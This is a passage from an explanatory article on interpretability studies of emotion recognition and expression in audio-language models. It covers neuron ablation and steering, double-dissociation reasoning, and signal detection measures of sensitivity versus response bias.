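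*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fuller test of this type on a text model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It sorted tasks into domains, such as language, and took the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each domain. Silencing the language neurons lowered scores by 19.6 points on language tasks and 0.4 points on tasks from other domains. Silencing the other domains' neurons also lowered scores on language tasks by only 0.4 points. The experiment therefore tests whether silencing a domain's neurons mainly harms that domain, and whether silencing other neurons leaves it mostly intact, with a p-value for each. The pattern held in every domain with three different ways of replacing a neuron's activity. Selectivity between language and other domains is easier to show than selectivity between anger and frustration, since the tasks have less in common.

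### Dissociations after brain damage

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage affects the mind, have argued for decades about what selective losses mean. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes a single dissociation as one patient doing very much better on one task than on another, and a double dissociation as two patients showing opposite patterns. For example, K.T. could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular ones, while W.B. could read 90% of real words but not the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain has one route for looking up known words and another for applying spelling rules.

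A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate routes, because one task may be harder than the other and so be impaired first by any damage. An emotion that is easily disrupted by any ablation raises the same problem. Task difficulty alone can't explain a double dissociation, in which one patient is impaired mainly on the first task and another mainly on the second.

Even so, damage to a single shared resource can produce two opposite profiles. Suppose that, as damage grows, accuracy on irregular words starts to fall early but declines slowly, while accuracy on made-up words holds up under mild damage and then drops sharply. A mildly damaged patient might read 60% of irregular words and 90% of made-up ones, and a severely damaged patient 40% and 20%. Their profiles are opposite, but the first patient is better at both tasks. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. To rule it out,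 each patient must do better than the other on one of the tasks.

In the emotion experiments, the neuron sets correspond to patients and the emotions to tasks. Zhao and colleagues compare the effects of different sets on the same emotion, which is necessary to exclude a resource artefact. Silencing the anger neurons impairs anger recognition more than silencing the happiness neurons does, and the order is reversed for happiness. If one set were simply more damaging than the other, silencing it would impair recognition of both emotions more.

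Damage to the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, often impairs the recognition of fear in faces. *Impaired auditory recognition of fear and anger following bilateral amygdala lesions* (Scott, Young and colleagues, 1997) describes a woman, D.R., who had normal hearing but trouble perceiving the intonation that conveys emotion. Fear and anger were the worst affected, as they are for faces. Scott and colleagues concluded that the amygdala's role in recognizing these emotions extends beyond vision.

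Adolphs and Tranel (1999), in *Intact recognition of emotional prosody following amygdala damage*, tested two people with complete damage to the amygdala on both sides. One had damage only to the amygdala and was entirely normal at recognizing emotion from intonation. The other had further damage, especially in the right hemisphere, and was normal on most measures but not all. Adolphs and Tranel suggested that areas outside the amygdala may matter more for recognizing emotion in the voice.

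Later studies of patients with damage on both sides still had mixed results, according to *Multimodal emotion perception after anterior temporal lobectomy (ATL)*. Some found no loss in recognizing emotion in voices, one found a general impairment, and others found impairments specific to fear, surprise or anger.

Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2013), in *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, tried to remove some of the reasons for disagreement. They tested twin sisters whose amygdalae had largely calcified because of a rare genetic disease. The recordings used two meaningless sentences, so the sisters could judge only by the voice. When asked to pick one of six emotions, they did as well as 25 healthy listeners. The sisters also chose between "fearful" and "neutral" for each recording. Healthy listeners were right 99% of the time on strongly expressed fear, so the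 test included weakly expressed emotions too. On weak fear, one sister scored close to the average of 16 healthy women and the other matched the best of them.

Bach and colleagues suggest that damage outside the amygdala caused the earlier deficits, and that even a fairly selective operation may have harmed nearby tissue. They can't rule out that intact parts of the sisters' amygdalae, or other regions that had taken over, supported their performance.

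Researchers who silence neurons avoid many of these difficulties. They know exactly which neurons they have silenced, they can test thousands of clips, and they can repeat the experiment on the same model with a different set of neurons. But knowing which neurons were silenced doesn't show everything those neurons do, and a list of 1,760 may include some that do other work, much as a lesion may spread beyond the amygdala.

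### Double dissociation in a single network

Even a perfect double dissociation would not prove that a model has separate parts for separate emotions. In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) damaged a small neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Some damage impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and other damage did the reverse, although the network had no separate component for either kind of word.

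McClelland and Lupyan explain how this double dissociation arose in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*. Concrete words had more features of meaning in the network, so they made better use of the connections that looped back and cleaned up the meaning, and depended less on the forward connections from the spelling. Damaging the forward connections therefore hurt abstract words more, while damaging the loops hurt concrete words more.

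McClelland and Lupyan added an example of their own, a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. They impaired it in one of two ways before training:

| Verbs correct (%) | Regular | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| No impairment | 100 | 100 |
| 80% of connections removed | 75 | 22 |
| Regular ending missed 60% of the time | 38 | 97 |

Each impaired network does better than the other on one kind of verb, so the pattern cannot be explained by one kind needing more of the network's resources. Yet a single intact network handles both kinds. McClelland and Lupyan do not defend the second impairment as a realistic model of children, and impairing a network before it learns differs from silencing neurons afterwards.

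*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* raises a different problem. In a network with a single mechanism, apparent double dissociations were the extremes of a bell curve of performance. Anyone who causes random damage enough times and publishes the two most striking cases will find one. This is a serious worry for studies of single patients, but much less so for the January study, because Zhao and colleagues picked the neurons before testing them and averaged over every emotion.

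Bullinaria replies to Plaut that their disagreement is largely about words. He argues that parts of Plaut's network specialized, even though nobody built them as separate components, and that these parts could reasonably be called modules. In earlier work with Chater, Bullinaria had concluded that damage to a fully distributed network produces only single dissociations, as long as the network is large enough that no single unit acts as a module. He later found that general damage to such a network can produce a double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency protects the irregular items and regularity protects the rare ones.

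Something like Plaut's example could happen with emotion neurons. Suppose that an audio-language model identifies anger mostly by loudness and sadness mostly by words. Neurons that carry loudness would then be more active for anger, and those that carry certain words more active for sadness. Silencing each group would impair recognition of a different emotion, producing a double dissociation even though neither group represents an emotion. On recordings where a sad speaker shouts, the "anger" neurons might matter a great deal for recognizing sadness. The selective effect would be real, but it would reflect the cues that happen to accompany each emotion in the corpus.

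### The profile of a convincing result

The table below uses invented numbers to show what persuasive results from a deactivation experiment would look like for four emotions. The last column gives the change in the percentage of words the model transcribes wrongly on clips of the target emotion.

| Neurons silenced | Angry clips | Happy clips | Neutral clips | Sad clips | Transcription errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
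| Anger | −14 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +0.2 |
| Happiness | −2 | −12 | 0 | −1 | +0.1 |
| Neutral | 0 | −1 | −10 | +1 | 0.0 |
| Sadness | −1 | +1 | −2 | −13 | +0.3 |
| Most damaging of 200 matched sets | −3 | −4 | −3 | −3 | +0.4 |

Recognition of each emotion drops most when its own neurons are ablated, and ablating each set of neurons harms recognition of its own emotion more than any other. The effects on other emotions are individually small, so their average doesn't hide large changes in opposite directions. The matched sets in the last row have the same number of neurons in each layer and the same activity on the test clips, and even the most damaging of them causes much smaller losses than those on the diagonal. The model can still recognize the speakers' words after ablation.

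Each entry in the table would need a confidence interval that accounts for several clips coming from the same speaker. Recall for each emotion would have to start high enough to fall by 15 points or more, which excludes fear in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and probably in Qwen2.5-Omni. The table should also look much the same on recordings of fixed sentences in which loudness varies within each emotion as well as between emotions. Neurons that respond only to the words or the volume would then no longer produce the diagonal pattern.

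## Amplifying neurons and what a gain shows

Researchers also do the opposite of deactivation. They raise the activity of the anger neurons while the model runs and check whether it labels more angry clips correctly.

### Four ways to raise activity

Zhao and colleagues steer a model by multiplying. For every neuron on an emotion's list, they replace the gate value g with

gain: new g = (1 + α) × g

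and leave all other neurons alone. The number α sets the strength, and α = −1 gives deactivation. Because a neuron contributes g × v × w to the output, a gain with α = 0.5 has the same effect as lengthening w by half. Steering by gain is therefore equivalent to a temporary edit of the model's weights.

In the March study of speech generation, Zhao and colleagues also tried two other changes to the gate:

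shift: new g = g + α

floor: new g = the larger of g and α

Other researchers leave individual neurons alone and add a direction d to the hidden state h, the vector that passes from layer to layer at each position:

direction: new h = h + α × d

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered a text model this way with emotion directions in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) built the direction from the features of a sparse autoencoder. They trained the autoencoder, which has 4,096 features, on the hidden states of IndexTTS2, a text-to-speech model, and picked the features that were active more often for an emotion than for neutral speech with the same words and voice. Each feature has its own direction in the hidden state, so adding α to the activity of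 the chosen features approximately equals adding α times the sum of their directions. A positive α induces the emotion in neutral speech, and a negative α suppresses it.

Neuron C from the earlier example shows how the methods differ. Its gate is 3 when open and 0 when closed, and it is open at 40% of positions in angry clips and 5% in neutral ones.

| Average gate of neuron C | Angry clips | Neutral clips | Difference |
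|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.20 | 0.15 | 1.05 |
| Gain, α = 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.23 | 1.58 |
| Shift, α = 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.65 | 1.05 |
| Floor, α = 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |

The gain increases the difference in the gate between angry and neutral clips by half. The shift leaves that difference unchanged because it raises the gate equally everywhere, while the floor reduces the difference because it raises the gate only where it was closed. The shift and the floor also let v through at positions where the model had blocked it, and v may push in either direction there.

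This may be why only the gain worked well in the March study. Shifts and floors moved speech toward sadness but did not consistently improve results across the four emotions tested. Zhao and colleagues chose different values of α for each method to keep the strengths roughly comparable, so shifts and floors might have worked better with other values.

### What a gain can supply

A gain multiplies whatever activity the clip produces, so if a neuron's gate is near zero on a particular angry clip, it stays near zero at any reasonable α. Adding a direction, by contrast, puts the same vector into the hidden state for every clip.

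Suppose a speech model adds up the evidence for each emotion and picks the emotion with the most, and that all its evidence for anger comes from the anger neurons. If an angry clip has 5 units of evidence for anger and 6 for the strongest rival emotion, the model gets it wrong. A gain of α = 0.5 multiplies the evidence for anger by 1.5, to 7.5, and the model answers "anger". A clip with 3 units for anger rises only to 4.5 and stays wrong. At this α, the gain corrects only near misses, clips on which the evidence for anger was already more than two-thirds of the rival's.

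This limits what it can mean to call the neurons sufficient. In logic, a sufficient condition guarantees the result without anything else. Some interpretability experiments test something close to that by keeping a few components and removing the rest, as Banerjee and colleagues did when the top 20% of components reproduced their model's behavior. Steering leaves the whole model in place. Zhao and colleagues write in the January study that amplified neurons can be sufficient to bias predictions toward their emotion, which is a much weaker claim. By analogy with the loss under deactivation, it can be written as

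gain(S, e, α) = recall for e with the set S amplified − recall for e in the intact model

and a set is sufficient to the degree that its gain exceeds the gain from random sets of the same size. A positive gain means that more of this activity, on top of everything the model already does with the clip, tips some answers.

A stronger test would be to copy the anger neurons' activity from an angry clip into a run on a neutral clip and check whether the model then answers "anger". The speech studies scale, shift and clamp activity, but they do not copy it from one clip to another.

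### Steering recognition

The table shows the January results for steering, averaged over the three corpora. Each cell gives the self-effect and then the mean cross-effect, in percentage points.

| Selector | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConAct | +2.7 / −0.6 | +1.9 / −0.4 | +3.4 / −0.7 |
| MAD | +2.5 / −0.3 | +2.3 / −0.7 | +3.0 / −0.4 |
| LAPE | +0.4 / 0.0 | −0.4 / −0.3 | +1.1 / −0.3 |
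| LAP | +0.1 / 0.0 | −1.0 / −0.8 | −0.2 / 0.0 |
| Random | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The ConAct and MAD selectors again performed best. Amplifying the neurons they selected for an emotion raised recall for that emotion by 2 to 3 points, while amplifying those selected for another emotion lowered it slightly. Both selectors gave a positive self-effect in all nine combinations of model and corpus, which would be very unlikely if the true effect were zero.

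Individual results are less secure. MAD's self-effect for Qwen2.5-Omni on IEMOCAP was only 0.9 points, and random sets of neurons changed the same model's results by −0.5 on IEMOCAP and +0.6 on MELD. The LAP and LAPE results are even less secure. On MSP-Podcast, every LAP and LAPE figure for Audio Flamingo 3 is identical to the one for Qwen2.5-Omni, so at least one model's figures were probably copied by mistake, and the averages include them. The ConAct and MAD figures differ between the two models and look sound.

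The negative cross-effects are small, but they add up across the four other emotions. With ConAct, the total loss on those four is nearly as large as the gain on the target emotion, so steering may be moving answers from one label to another without making the model better at telling emotions apart.

Zhao and colleagues varied α for Qwen2.5-Omni on MELD. A small α changed recall mainly for the target emotion. A larger α raised the target's recall further but also modestly changed recall for other emotions. They suggest this spillover may show that the emotions' neurons depend on each other, since strong amplification could disturb computation that several emotions share. The threshold model predicts some spillover even without such dependence. When the anger neurons are amplified at α = 0.5, a happy clip is misclassified as angry only if its evidence for anger is at least two-thirds of its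 evidence for happiness, but at α = 2 one-third is enough.

### Why gains are smaller than losses

In the January study, silencing the ConAct neurons lowered the three models' recall by 11.7 to 14.6 points, and amplifying them raised it by 1.9 to 3.4. Part of this difference comes from the size of the intervention. Deactivation moves the gates to zero, a change of −1 in α, while steering at α = 0.5 moves them half as far in the other direction. If recall changed in proportion to α, the gain would be half the loss. Zhao and colleagues do not state which α they used for the January averages, so it is unclear how far the gains fall short of being proportional.

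The August studies report using α = 0.5. In the companion study on speech and faces, Zhao and colleagues tested speech recognition in several models, including Google's Gemma-4-12B-it, on 150 MSP-Podcast clips per emotion.

| Self-effect on speech (points) | Deactivation | Steering, α = 0.5 | Gain as a share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B-it | −14.9 | +10.5 | 70% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −5.3 | +3.9 | 72% |
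| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −11.7 | +3.7 | 32% |

The gains for Gemma and MiniCPM are larger than they would be if they were proportional to the strength of the intervention, and only Qwen2.5-Omni's gain is smaller. In the multilingual study, Zhao and colleagues used neuron lists that pooled evidence from eight languages and reported self–cross gaps instead of self-effects. Across four models, the gaps under steering were 39% to 76% as large as those under deactivation. After adjusting for intervention strength, the asymmetry between steering and deactivation is much weaker than the January table suggests, and it depends on the model.

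Amplifying the anger neurons could still raise recall less than silencing them lowers it, even if the two interventions are equally strong. In the threshold model, silencing these neurons removes all the evidence for anger, so the model misses every angry clip it had recognized, however clear the anger was. Amplifying them recovers only the clips that fell just short of the threshold. A real model also uses other evidence, which is why recall only partly collapses under deactivation.

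Keeping only correctly classified clips can also make a gain less effective. This filter selects neurons that are active on recognized angry speech, but they may not be active on the angry clips the model missed, the only clips on which a gain can raise recall. Suppose neuron C's gate is open at 40% of positions in recognized angry clips but at only 10% in missed ones. A gain of 0.5 then adds an average of 0.6 to its gate on the recognized clips and only 0.15 on the missed ones. Researchers could test this explanation without new interventions by comparing the neurons' activity on missed and recognized clips.

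Zeroing a neuron can also exaggerate the loss in performance by passing misleading values to later layers, an effect called spoofing that Li and Janson found in a small text model. Increasing a gate by 50% probably keeps it closer to the values it took in training than holding it at zero for a whole clip.

Accuracy on some emotions is already too high for steering to improve it much. MiniCPM-o-4.5, for example, labels nearly every neutral clip correctly without steering. This ceiling can't explain the small average gains in the January study, because the models missed about half the clips and so had at least as much room to gain as to lose.

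### Steering without choosing an emotion

Targeted steering requires choosing which emotion to amplify. In the experiments, that choice depends on knowing the right answer, since the self-effect comes from amplifying, for example, anger neurons on clips that annotators labeled as angry. A method for improving recognition in practice would have to work without the label. Zhao and colleagues tried three such methods in the January study.

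2-Pass runs the model once, takes its answer, and runs it again with the neurons for that emotion amplified. Union amplifies the neurons on every emotion's list by the same factor, 1 + α. Mix amplifies every list too, but by different amounts. At each layer it computes

q(e) = the average gate value over the neurons for emotion e and over all positions

weight(e) = exp(q(e) / τ) / (sum of exp(q / τ) over all emotions)

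and multiplies the neurons for e by 1 + α × weight(e). The temperature τ sets how strongly the weights favor the most active emotion.

The table shows the changes in overall accuracy at α = 1, averaged over the three corpora, with τ = 0.5 for Mix.

| Change in accuracy (points) | Random neurons | 2-Pass | Mix | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.6 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −3.2 |
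| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

The largest average gain is 1 point, and Kimi-Audio did worse with all three. Gains this small are hard to tell from noise. Amplifying random neurons in Kimi-Audio raised its accuracy on IEMOCAP by 1.6 points at α = 0.3 and lowered it by 1.2 points at α = 1.

Zhao and colleagues take the results as a hint that the emotions interfere with one another. Amplifying all the neuron lists at once would push the model toward several emotions, and these effects might partly cancel. They acknowledge they did not test this directly, for example by amplifying two emotions' neurons together and comparing the result with amplifying each alone.

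Union would do little even without interference. If the model picks the emotion with the most evidence, multiplying the evidence for every emotion by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. Mix may have nearly the same effect. Suppose the average gate is 0.3 for one emotion's neurons and 0.2 for each of the other four. With α = 1 and τ = 0.5, Mix multiplies the leading emotion's neurons by 1.23 and the others by 1.19. A smaller τ would widen this gap.

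The 2-Pass result is the most informative. If amplifying an emotion's neurons only made the model more likely to name that emotion, the second answer would always match the first and accuracy would stay the same. Kimi-Audio's accuracy on IEMOCAP instead fell from 64.6% to 62.0% at α = 0.1 and to 60.6% at α = 1. Zhao and colleagues suggest that 2-Pass may reinforce early mistakes, but this can't explain the drop, because those answers were already wrong. On at least 4% of clips at α = 1, the model first named the right emotion and then gave a different or unusable answer when that emotion's neurons were amplified.

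The positive self-effects are therefore net figures. Targeted steering corrects the model's answer on some clips and makes it wrong on others, and for Kimi-Audio the second kind of change is not rare. Counting both kinds in the existing runs would show how reliably these neurons push the model toward their emotion.

### Steering the emotion a model expresses

In the March study, Zhao and colleagues applied the same kind of gain to emotional voice conversion, changing neutral speech to sound happy, angry, sad or surprised. They chose new lists of neurons for this task using conversions that had the requested emotion and kept the words nearly intact, then tested them on 1,500 neutral recordings by ten English speakers.

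They measured three outcomes. The match rate is the share of conversions that an automatic judge labels with the requested emotion. One judge was emotion2vec+large, a specialized classifier that correctly labeled 97.6% of 500 real recordings from the same database. The other was Qwen3-Omni-30B, an audio-language model they included to check for bias toward the words. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the original sentence. They computed it from the text the model writes alongside its speech, so it misses cases where the audio departs from that text. A separate model rated naturalness from 1 to 5.

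Conversion was hard even without steering. Qwen2.5-Omni produced an angry voice in only 2 of 1,500 attempts (0.13%), as judged by emotion2vec. Results also varied widely between judges. For happiness, the same model's success rate was 45.4% when judged by emotion2vec and 10.1% when judged by Qwen3-Omni.

The table gives the results for ConAct neurons at α = 1, with emotion2vec's figure first in each pair.

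| | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rate before steering (%) | 25.1 / 11.9 | 2.1 / 7.9 | 25.1 / 15.6 |
| Change with the requested emotion's neurons | +4.27 / +3.60 | −0.20 / +0.40 | +1.19 / +7.65 |
| Change with other emotions' neurons | +0.34 / −0.05 | −0.08 / +0.09 | −0.19 / +0.96 |
| Change with random neurons | +0.52 / +0.01 | −0.05 / +0.14 | −0.76 / −0.12 |
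| Word error rate before and after (%) | 19.0, 29.7 | 3.0, 3.0 | 2.8, 4.7 |

Kimi-Audio's starting rates here are averages across the four emotions. Zhao and colleagues print 15.6% and 7.1% instead, apparently because the figures shifted by one place.

The effect is clearest in Qwen2.5-Omni. By both judges' scores, the gain was about 4 points, and amplifying another emotion's neurons changed little. In Kimi-Audio, the gain is large by one judge's scores and small by the other's. Amplification had little effect on MiniCPM-o 4.5. That model rarely produced the requested emotion even without amplification, so it may have had few near misses that amplification could turn into successes.

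Steering Qwen2.5-Omni also changed what it said. The word error rate rose by nearly 11 points with the ConAct neurons and by 3.5 with random ones, though naturalness hardly changed. Steering neurons chosen from conversions that human listeners had accepted raised the error rate by only 5.6 points, but the gain in emotion was somewhat smaller.

Increasing the strength α raised both the match rate and the word error rate. With α between 0.3 and 0.5, the word error rate stayed within 2 points of its starting value, and the match rate rose by at most 2 points. At α = 2, the match rate rose by 8.9 points as measured by emotion2vec and by 20.7 as measured by Qwen3-Omni, but the word error rate reached 204%. Wrong and missing words can account for at most 100%, so more than half of these errors must be words the model added. Those added words may also explain some of the apparent gain in emotion.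 Qwen3-Omni, an audio-language model, probably relies on words when judging emotion, as other models of its kind do, and its estimate rose more than twice as much as that of emotion2vec, an acoustic classifier.

Twenty listeners each compared 100 pairs of steered and unsteered clips from Qwen2.5-Omni at α = 1, without knowing which was which, and chose the clip that better matched the requested emotion. They preferred the steered clip 62% of the time and the unsteered one 27% of the time, and were undecided on the other 11%. The preference for steered clips was strongest for happiness (69%) and weakest for anger (54%). A 62% preference is compatible with a 4-point rise in match rate, because a listener can hear that one clip sounds slightly sadder than another even if a classifier would label both neutral.

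The listening test had no clips steered with random neurons, so some of the preference could come from any disturbance that makes a flat voice less flat. However, steering random neurons barely changed the match rate. Listeners also heard the words, which steering had changed in some clips.

### Whether control over expression bears on recognition

These results show that scaling a small set of decoder neurons changes the emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni's speech. They would support the recognition experiments if the model used the same representation of anger for hearing and speaking, but they don't show that it does.

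In voice conversion, the prompt names the target emotion and the input recording is always neutral, so activity that distinguishes one emotion from another cannot come from emotion in the recording. A neuron that is more active when the model succeeds in sounding angry may encode the instruction to sound angry, or part of the plan for an angry delivery. In the recognition task, the emotion is in the recording and the prompt lists all the options. A neuron could help the model produce an emotion without helping it recognize one, or the reverse.

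Amplifying MiniCPM-o 4.5's recognition neurons at α = 0.5 raised recall by 3.9 points in the companion study, while amplifying its conversion neurons at α = 1 did almost nothing. The two experiments are only loosely comparable because they used different neuron lists, recordings and measures. Even so, a model can evidently respond to steering when it names emotions but not when it expresses them.

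The direct test is to amplify recognition neurons during conversion and conversion neurons during recognition. If amplifying the anger-recognition neurons made the model's own voice angrier, the case for a shared representation would be much stronger. In the January study, Zhao and colleagues list this kind of transfer to speech generation as an open question. The March study does not answer it, because its neurons were selected afresh from the model's own conversions.

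## Recognition or a habit of answering

Neurons that hold no information about the speaker, and only make the answer "anger" more likely on every clip, could produce much the same selective losses and gains as the neurons in the January study. Ablating or steering them would not change how well the model tells angry speech from other speech.

A model labels fewer angry clips correctly if it detects anger less well, but also if it answers "anger" less readily, so recall alone can't distinguish these cases. The two cases differ in how the model labels the other clips.

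### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two changes. A hit is an angry clip that the model labels "anger", so the hit rate is the same as recall for anger. A false alarm is a clip of another emotion that the model labels "anger". The theory assumes that each clip supplies some amount of evidence for anger and that the model answers "anger" when the evidence passes a cutoff. If the evidence follows a normal distribution among the angry clips and another among the rest, with equal spread, two numbers describe the model's behavior:

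d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z(p) is the value with a fraction p of the standard normal distribution below it, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.15) = −1.04. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the averages of the two groups. It is zero for a model that answers "anger" equally often whether or not the speaker is angry. Response bias, c, is zero when the cutoff lies midway between the two averages, and it rises as the model needs more evidence to answer "anger".

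The invented example below has 200 angry clips and 800 clips of other emotions, the same numbers as the January test sets for IEMOCAP and MELD. Masks A and B each silence a different set of neurons.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 60% (120 clips) | 15% (120 clips) | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Mask A | 45% (90 clips) | 7.5% (60 clips) | 1.31 | 0.78 |
| Mask B | 45% (90 clips) | 15% (120 clips) | 0.91 | 0.58 |

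Recall falls by 15 points under both masks, so a study that reported only recall would miss the difference between them. Under mask A, the model also gives half as many false alarms, and its ability to tell angry clips from others stays the same. It has only become less likely to answer "anger", and when it does, it is right 60% of the time instead of 50%. Under mask B, the model misses 30 more angry clips but still mislabels 120 others as angry, so it has become worse at telling the two apart.

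With this many clips, d′ has a standard error of about 0.1, so a fall from 1.29 to 0.91 would be distinguishable from noise, but a fall of 0.1 would not.

The formula simplifies a task with five options, where evidence for anger competes with evidence for four other emotions. Researchers can avoid assuming normal distributions by recording the probability the model gives to "anger" on every clip, even when it answers something else. They can then compute how often a random angry clip gets a higher probability than a random clip of another emotion. This figure, the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It doesn't change if the model's score for "anger" rises or falls by the same amount on every clip. If the distributions are normal, the baseline d′ of 1.29 corresponds to an AUC of 0.82.

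### What the published cross-effects allow

In the January study, Zhao and colleagues report how each intervention changes accuracy on each emotion's clips, but not which wrong labels the model gives. The cross-effects, or changes in accuracy on the other emotions' clips, still provide some evidence. If silencing the anger neurons only discourages the answer "anger", some happy clips previously mislabeled "anger" will get another label, sometimes the right one. Recall for the other emotions should then rise slightly, and under steering it should fall slightly. The average cross-effects for ConAct neurons have these signs in all three models.

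The clearest case is Qwen2.5-Omni on MELD, where silencing an emotion's own neurons lowered recall for that emotion by 19.6 points and raised recall for each other emotion by 3.4 points on average. The unaltered model classified 45.3% of the 1,000 clips correctly, so it gave 547 wrong answers, or about 109 false alarms per label. This gives a rough estimate of 0.98 for its average d′.

For bias alone to explain the lost recall, false alarms for the silenced emotion would have to fall from 109 to about 41, with the other 68 clips getting different labels. The rise of 3.4 points amounts to 27 clips, so about 40% of those 68 would have ended up correctly labeled. This is plausible, since picking one of the four remaining labels at random would be right 25% of the time. But if the model lost only those 27 false alarms, its d′ would have fallen to about 0.61, a real loss of sensitivity. The published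 figures are compatible with both a change in bias alone and a loss of sensitivity.

The same calculation with each model's averages over the three corpora gives a less even picture.

| Per 1,000 clips, ConAct neurons | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that must disappear if only bias changed | 50 | 36 | 46 |
| Net gain in correct labels on other emotions | 14 | 3.5 | 5.6 |
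| Gain as a share of freed clips | 28% | 10% | 12% |

For Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, the gains are only about half of what random relabeling would produce, even though a model's second choice should be right more often than a random one. Bias alone therefore explains these two models poorly, and silencing the neurons probably impaired their emotion recognition somewhat. Kimi-Audio also sometimes switched from a correct answer to a wrong one when the researchers amplified the neurons for the correct answer, which a simple bias toward that answer could not cause. The estimate treats the five emotions as alike and assumes that every answer named a valid option, so it can't replace a count of the actual false alarms.

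### Default answers

A model can have a strong response bias before anyone alters it. In the August study, MiniCPM-o-4.5 correctly identified 98.8% of neutral clips, but only 20.3% of angry clips, 17.7% of happy ones, 13.7% of sad ones and 0.8% of fearful ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the high score for neutral to the model predicting it by default, which shuffling the options can't correct because "neutral" is on every list.

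The model misses about 87% of non-neutral clips. If it calls all of those neutral, its d′ for neutral is about 1.1, lower than the 1.29 of the invented model that finds only 60% of angry clips. Its 98.8% recall on neutral clips is therefore very weak evidence of sensitivity.

A recall near zero can be just as misleading. If MiniCPM-o-4.5 answered "fear" on 0.8% of fearful clips and 0.1% of others, its d′ for fear would be about 0.7. It would then have some ability to detect fear, even though it almost never answered "fear".

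A model might call a clip neutral because it lacks evidence for anything else, in which case it need not have any neurons dedicated to detecting neutral speech. Zhao and colleagues argue that suppressing neurons selective for neutral speech can't remove such a default prediction, which helps explain why the effects are weaker for neutral than for anger.

Steering can improve the accuracy of a model that answers "neutral" too often without improving its sensitivity. Suppose its d′ for anger is 1.3 and steering raises recall for anger from 20% to 40% purely by moving the cutoff. On 200 angry clips and 800 others, the model gains 40 hits and adds about 35 false alarms. Most of those false alarms fall on clips it had already mislabeled, so it loses only about 11 correct answers. Overall accuracy rises by nearly 3 points because the model answers "neutral" less often.

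### Edits that bias the answer

Peng and Nuchged directly tested whether audio-language models fail to detect cues in the voice or detect them but don't use them. Their paper, *Represented but Ignored*, covers Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Audio Flamingo 3, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which combines a Whisper encoder with the text model Llama 3.1 8B. The recordings they compare have the same or nearly the same words. In one corpus, British speakers read sentences such as "He is on the lilo" as a statement or a question. In CREMA-D and VESUS, actors speak the same lines in several emotions.

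The researchers distinguish three kinds of failure. In a perception failure, the cue is lost before it reaches the language model. In an interpretation failure, the language model represents the wrong category. In what they call underuse, the right category is present inside the model but has too little effect on the answer.

They looked for each failure at a different stage. To check perception, they trained simple classifiers on the activity that the projector passes to the language model. For the three models with Whisper-style encoders, these classifiers picked the correct emotion out of four 69% to 92% of the time. Phi-4-multimodal lost most of the emotional information before it reached the language model, and on VESUS its classifier did no better than one trained on an encoder with random weights.

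To check interpretation, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activity of an earlier layer. This estimates how strongly the model would favor "angry" over "neutral" if it stopped at that layer. They scored these estimates with AUC, so a general preference for one answer could not lower the score. The best layer's AUC was between 0.81 and 1.00 in eight of the eleven combinations of model and corpus.

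To check whether the models use the recording, they compared recall with the recording, with only a transcript, and with a transcript plus a written cue such as "(with anger)". With the recording, Audio Flamingo 3's recall rose 92% of the way from its transcript-only level to its written-cue level on CREMA-D, but only 43% of the way on VESUS. The figures for Qwen2.5-Omni were 48% and 24%. They classify seven of the eleven combinations as underuse.

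The most extreme case is DeSTA2.5-Audio on telling questions from statements. Its late activity separated the two perfectly, yet it answered "statement" on every clip unless the cue was written out. In signal detection terms, its internal sensitivity was perfect and its response bias was total. Some of the milder cases of underuse may also reflect bias, because the researchers compare recall, which response bias affects, with an internal measure that ignores it.

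They then computed a direction d for each pair of categories, for example the average hidden state for angry clips minus the average for neutral ones. They added α × d to the model's hidden state at one late layer, only at the position where the model is about to answer. This shifted the odds as expected in all 18 combinations of model and category pair.

They also copied the hidden state from one recording into the model's run on another recording by the same speaker but in the opposite category. For Qwen2.5-Omni on CREMA-D, copying the state of an angry clip into a neutral one raised the log-odds of "angry" by 3.37, which multiplies the odds by about 29. The reverse copy lowered them by 3.38. Copying at the first layer had no effect. Because these tests copied whole hidden states, they show that the late-layer state influences the answer but not which neurons are responsible.

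The table gives recall as the added direction gets stronger.

| Recall (%) | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, angry clips, CREMA-D | 36.6 | 75.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, angry clips, VESUS | 16.8 | 23.8 | 33.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, angry clips, VESUS | 61.4 | 89.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
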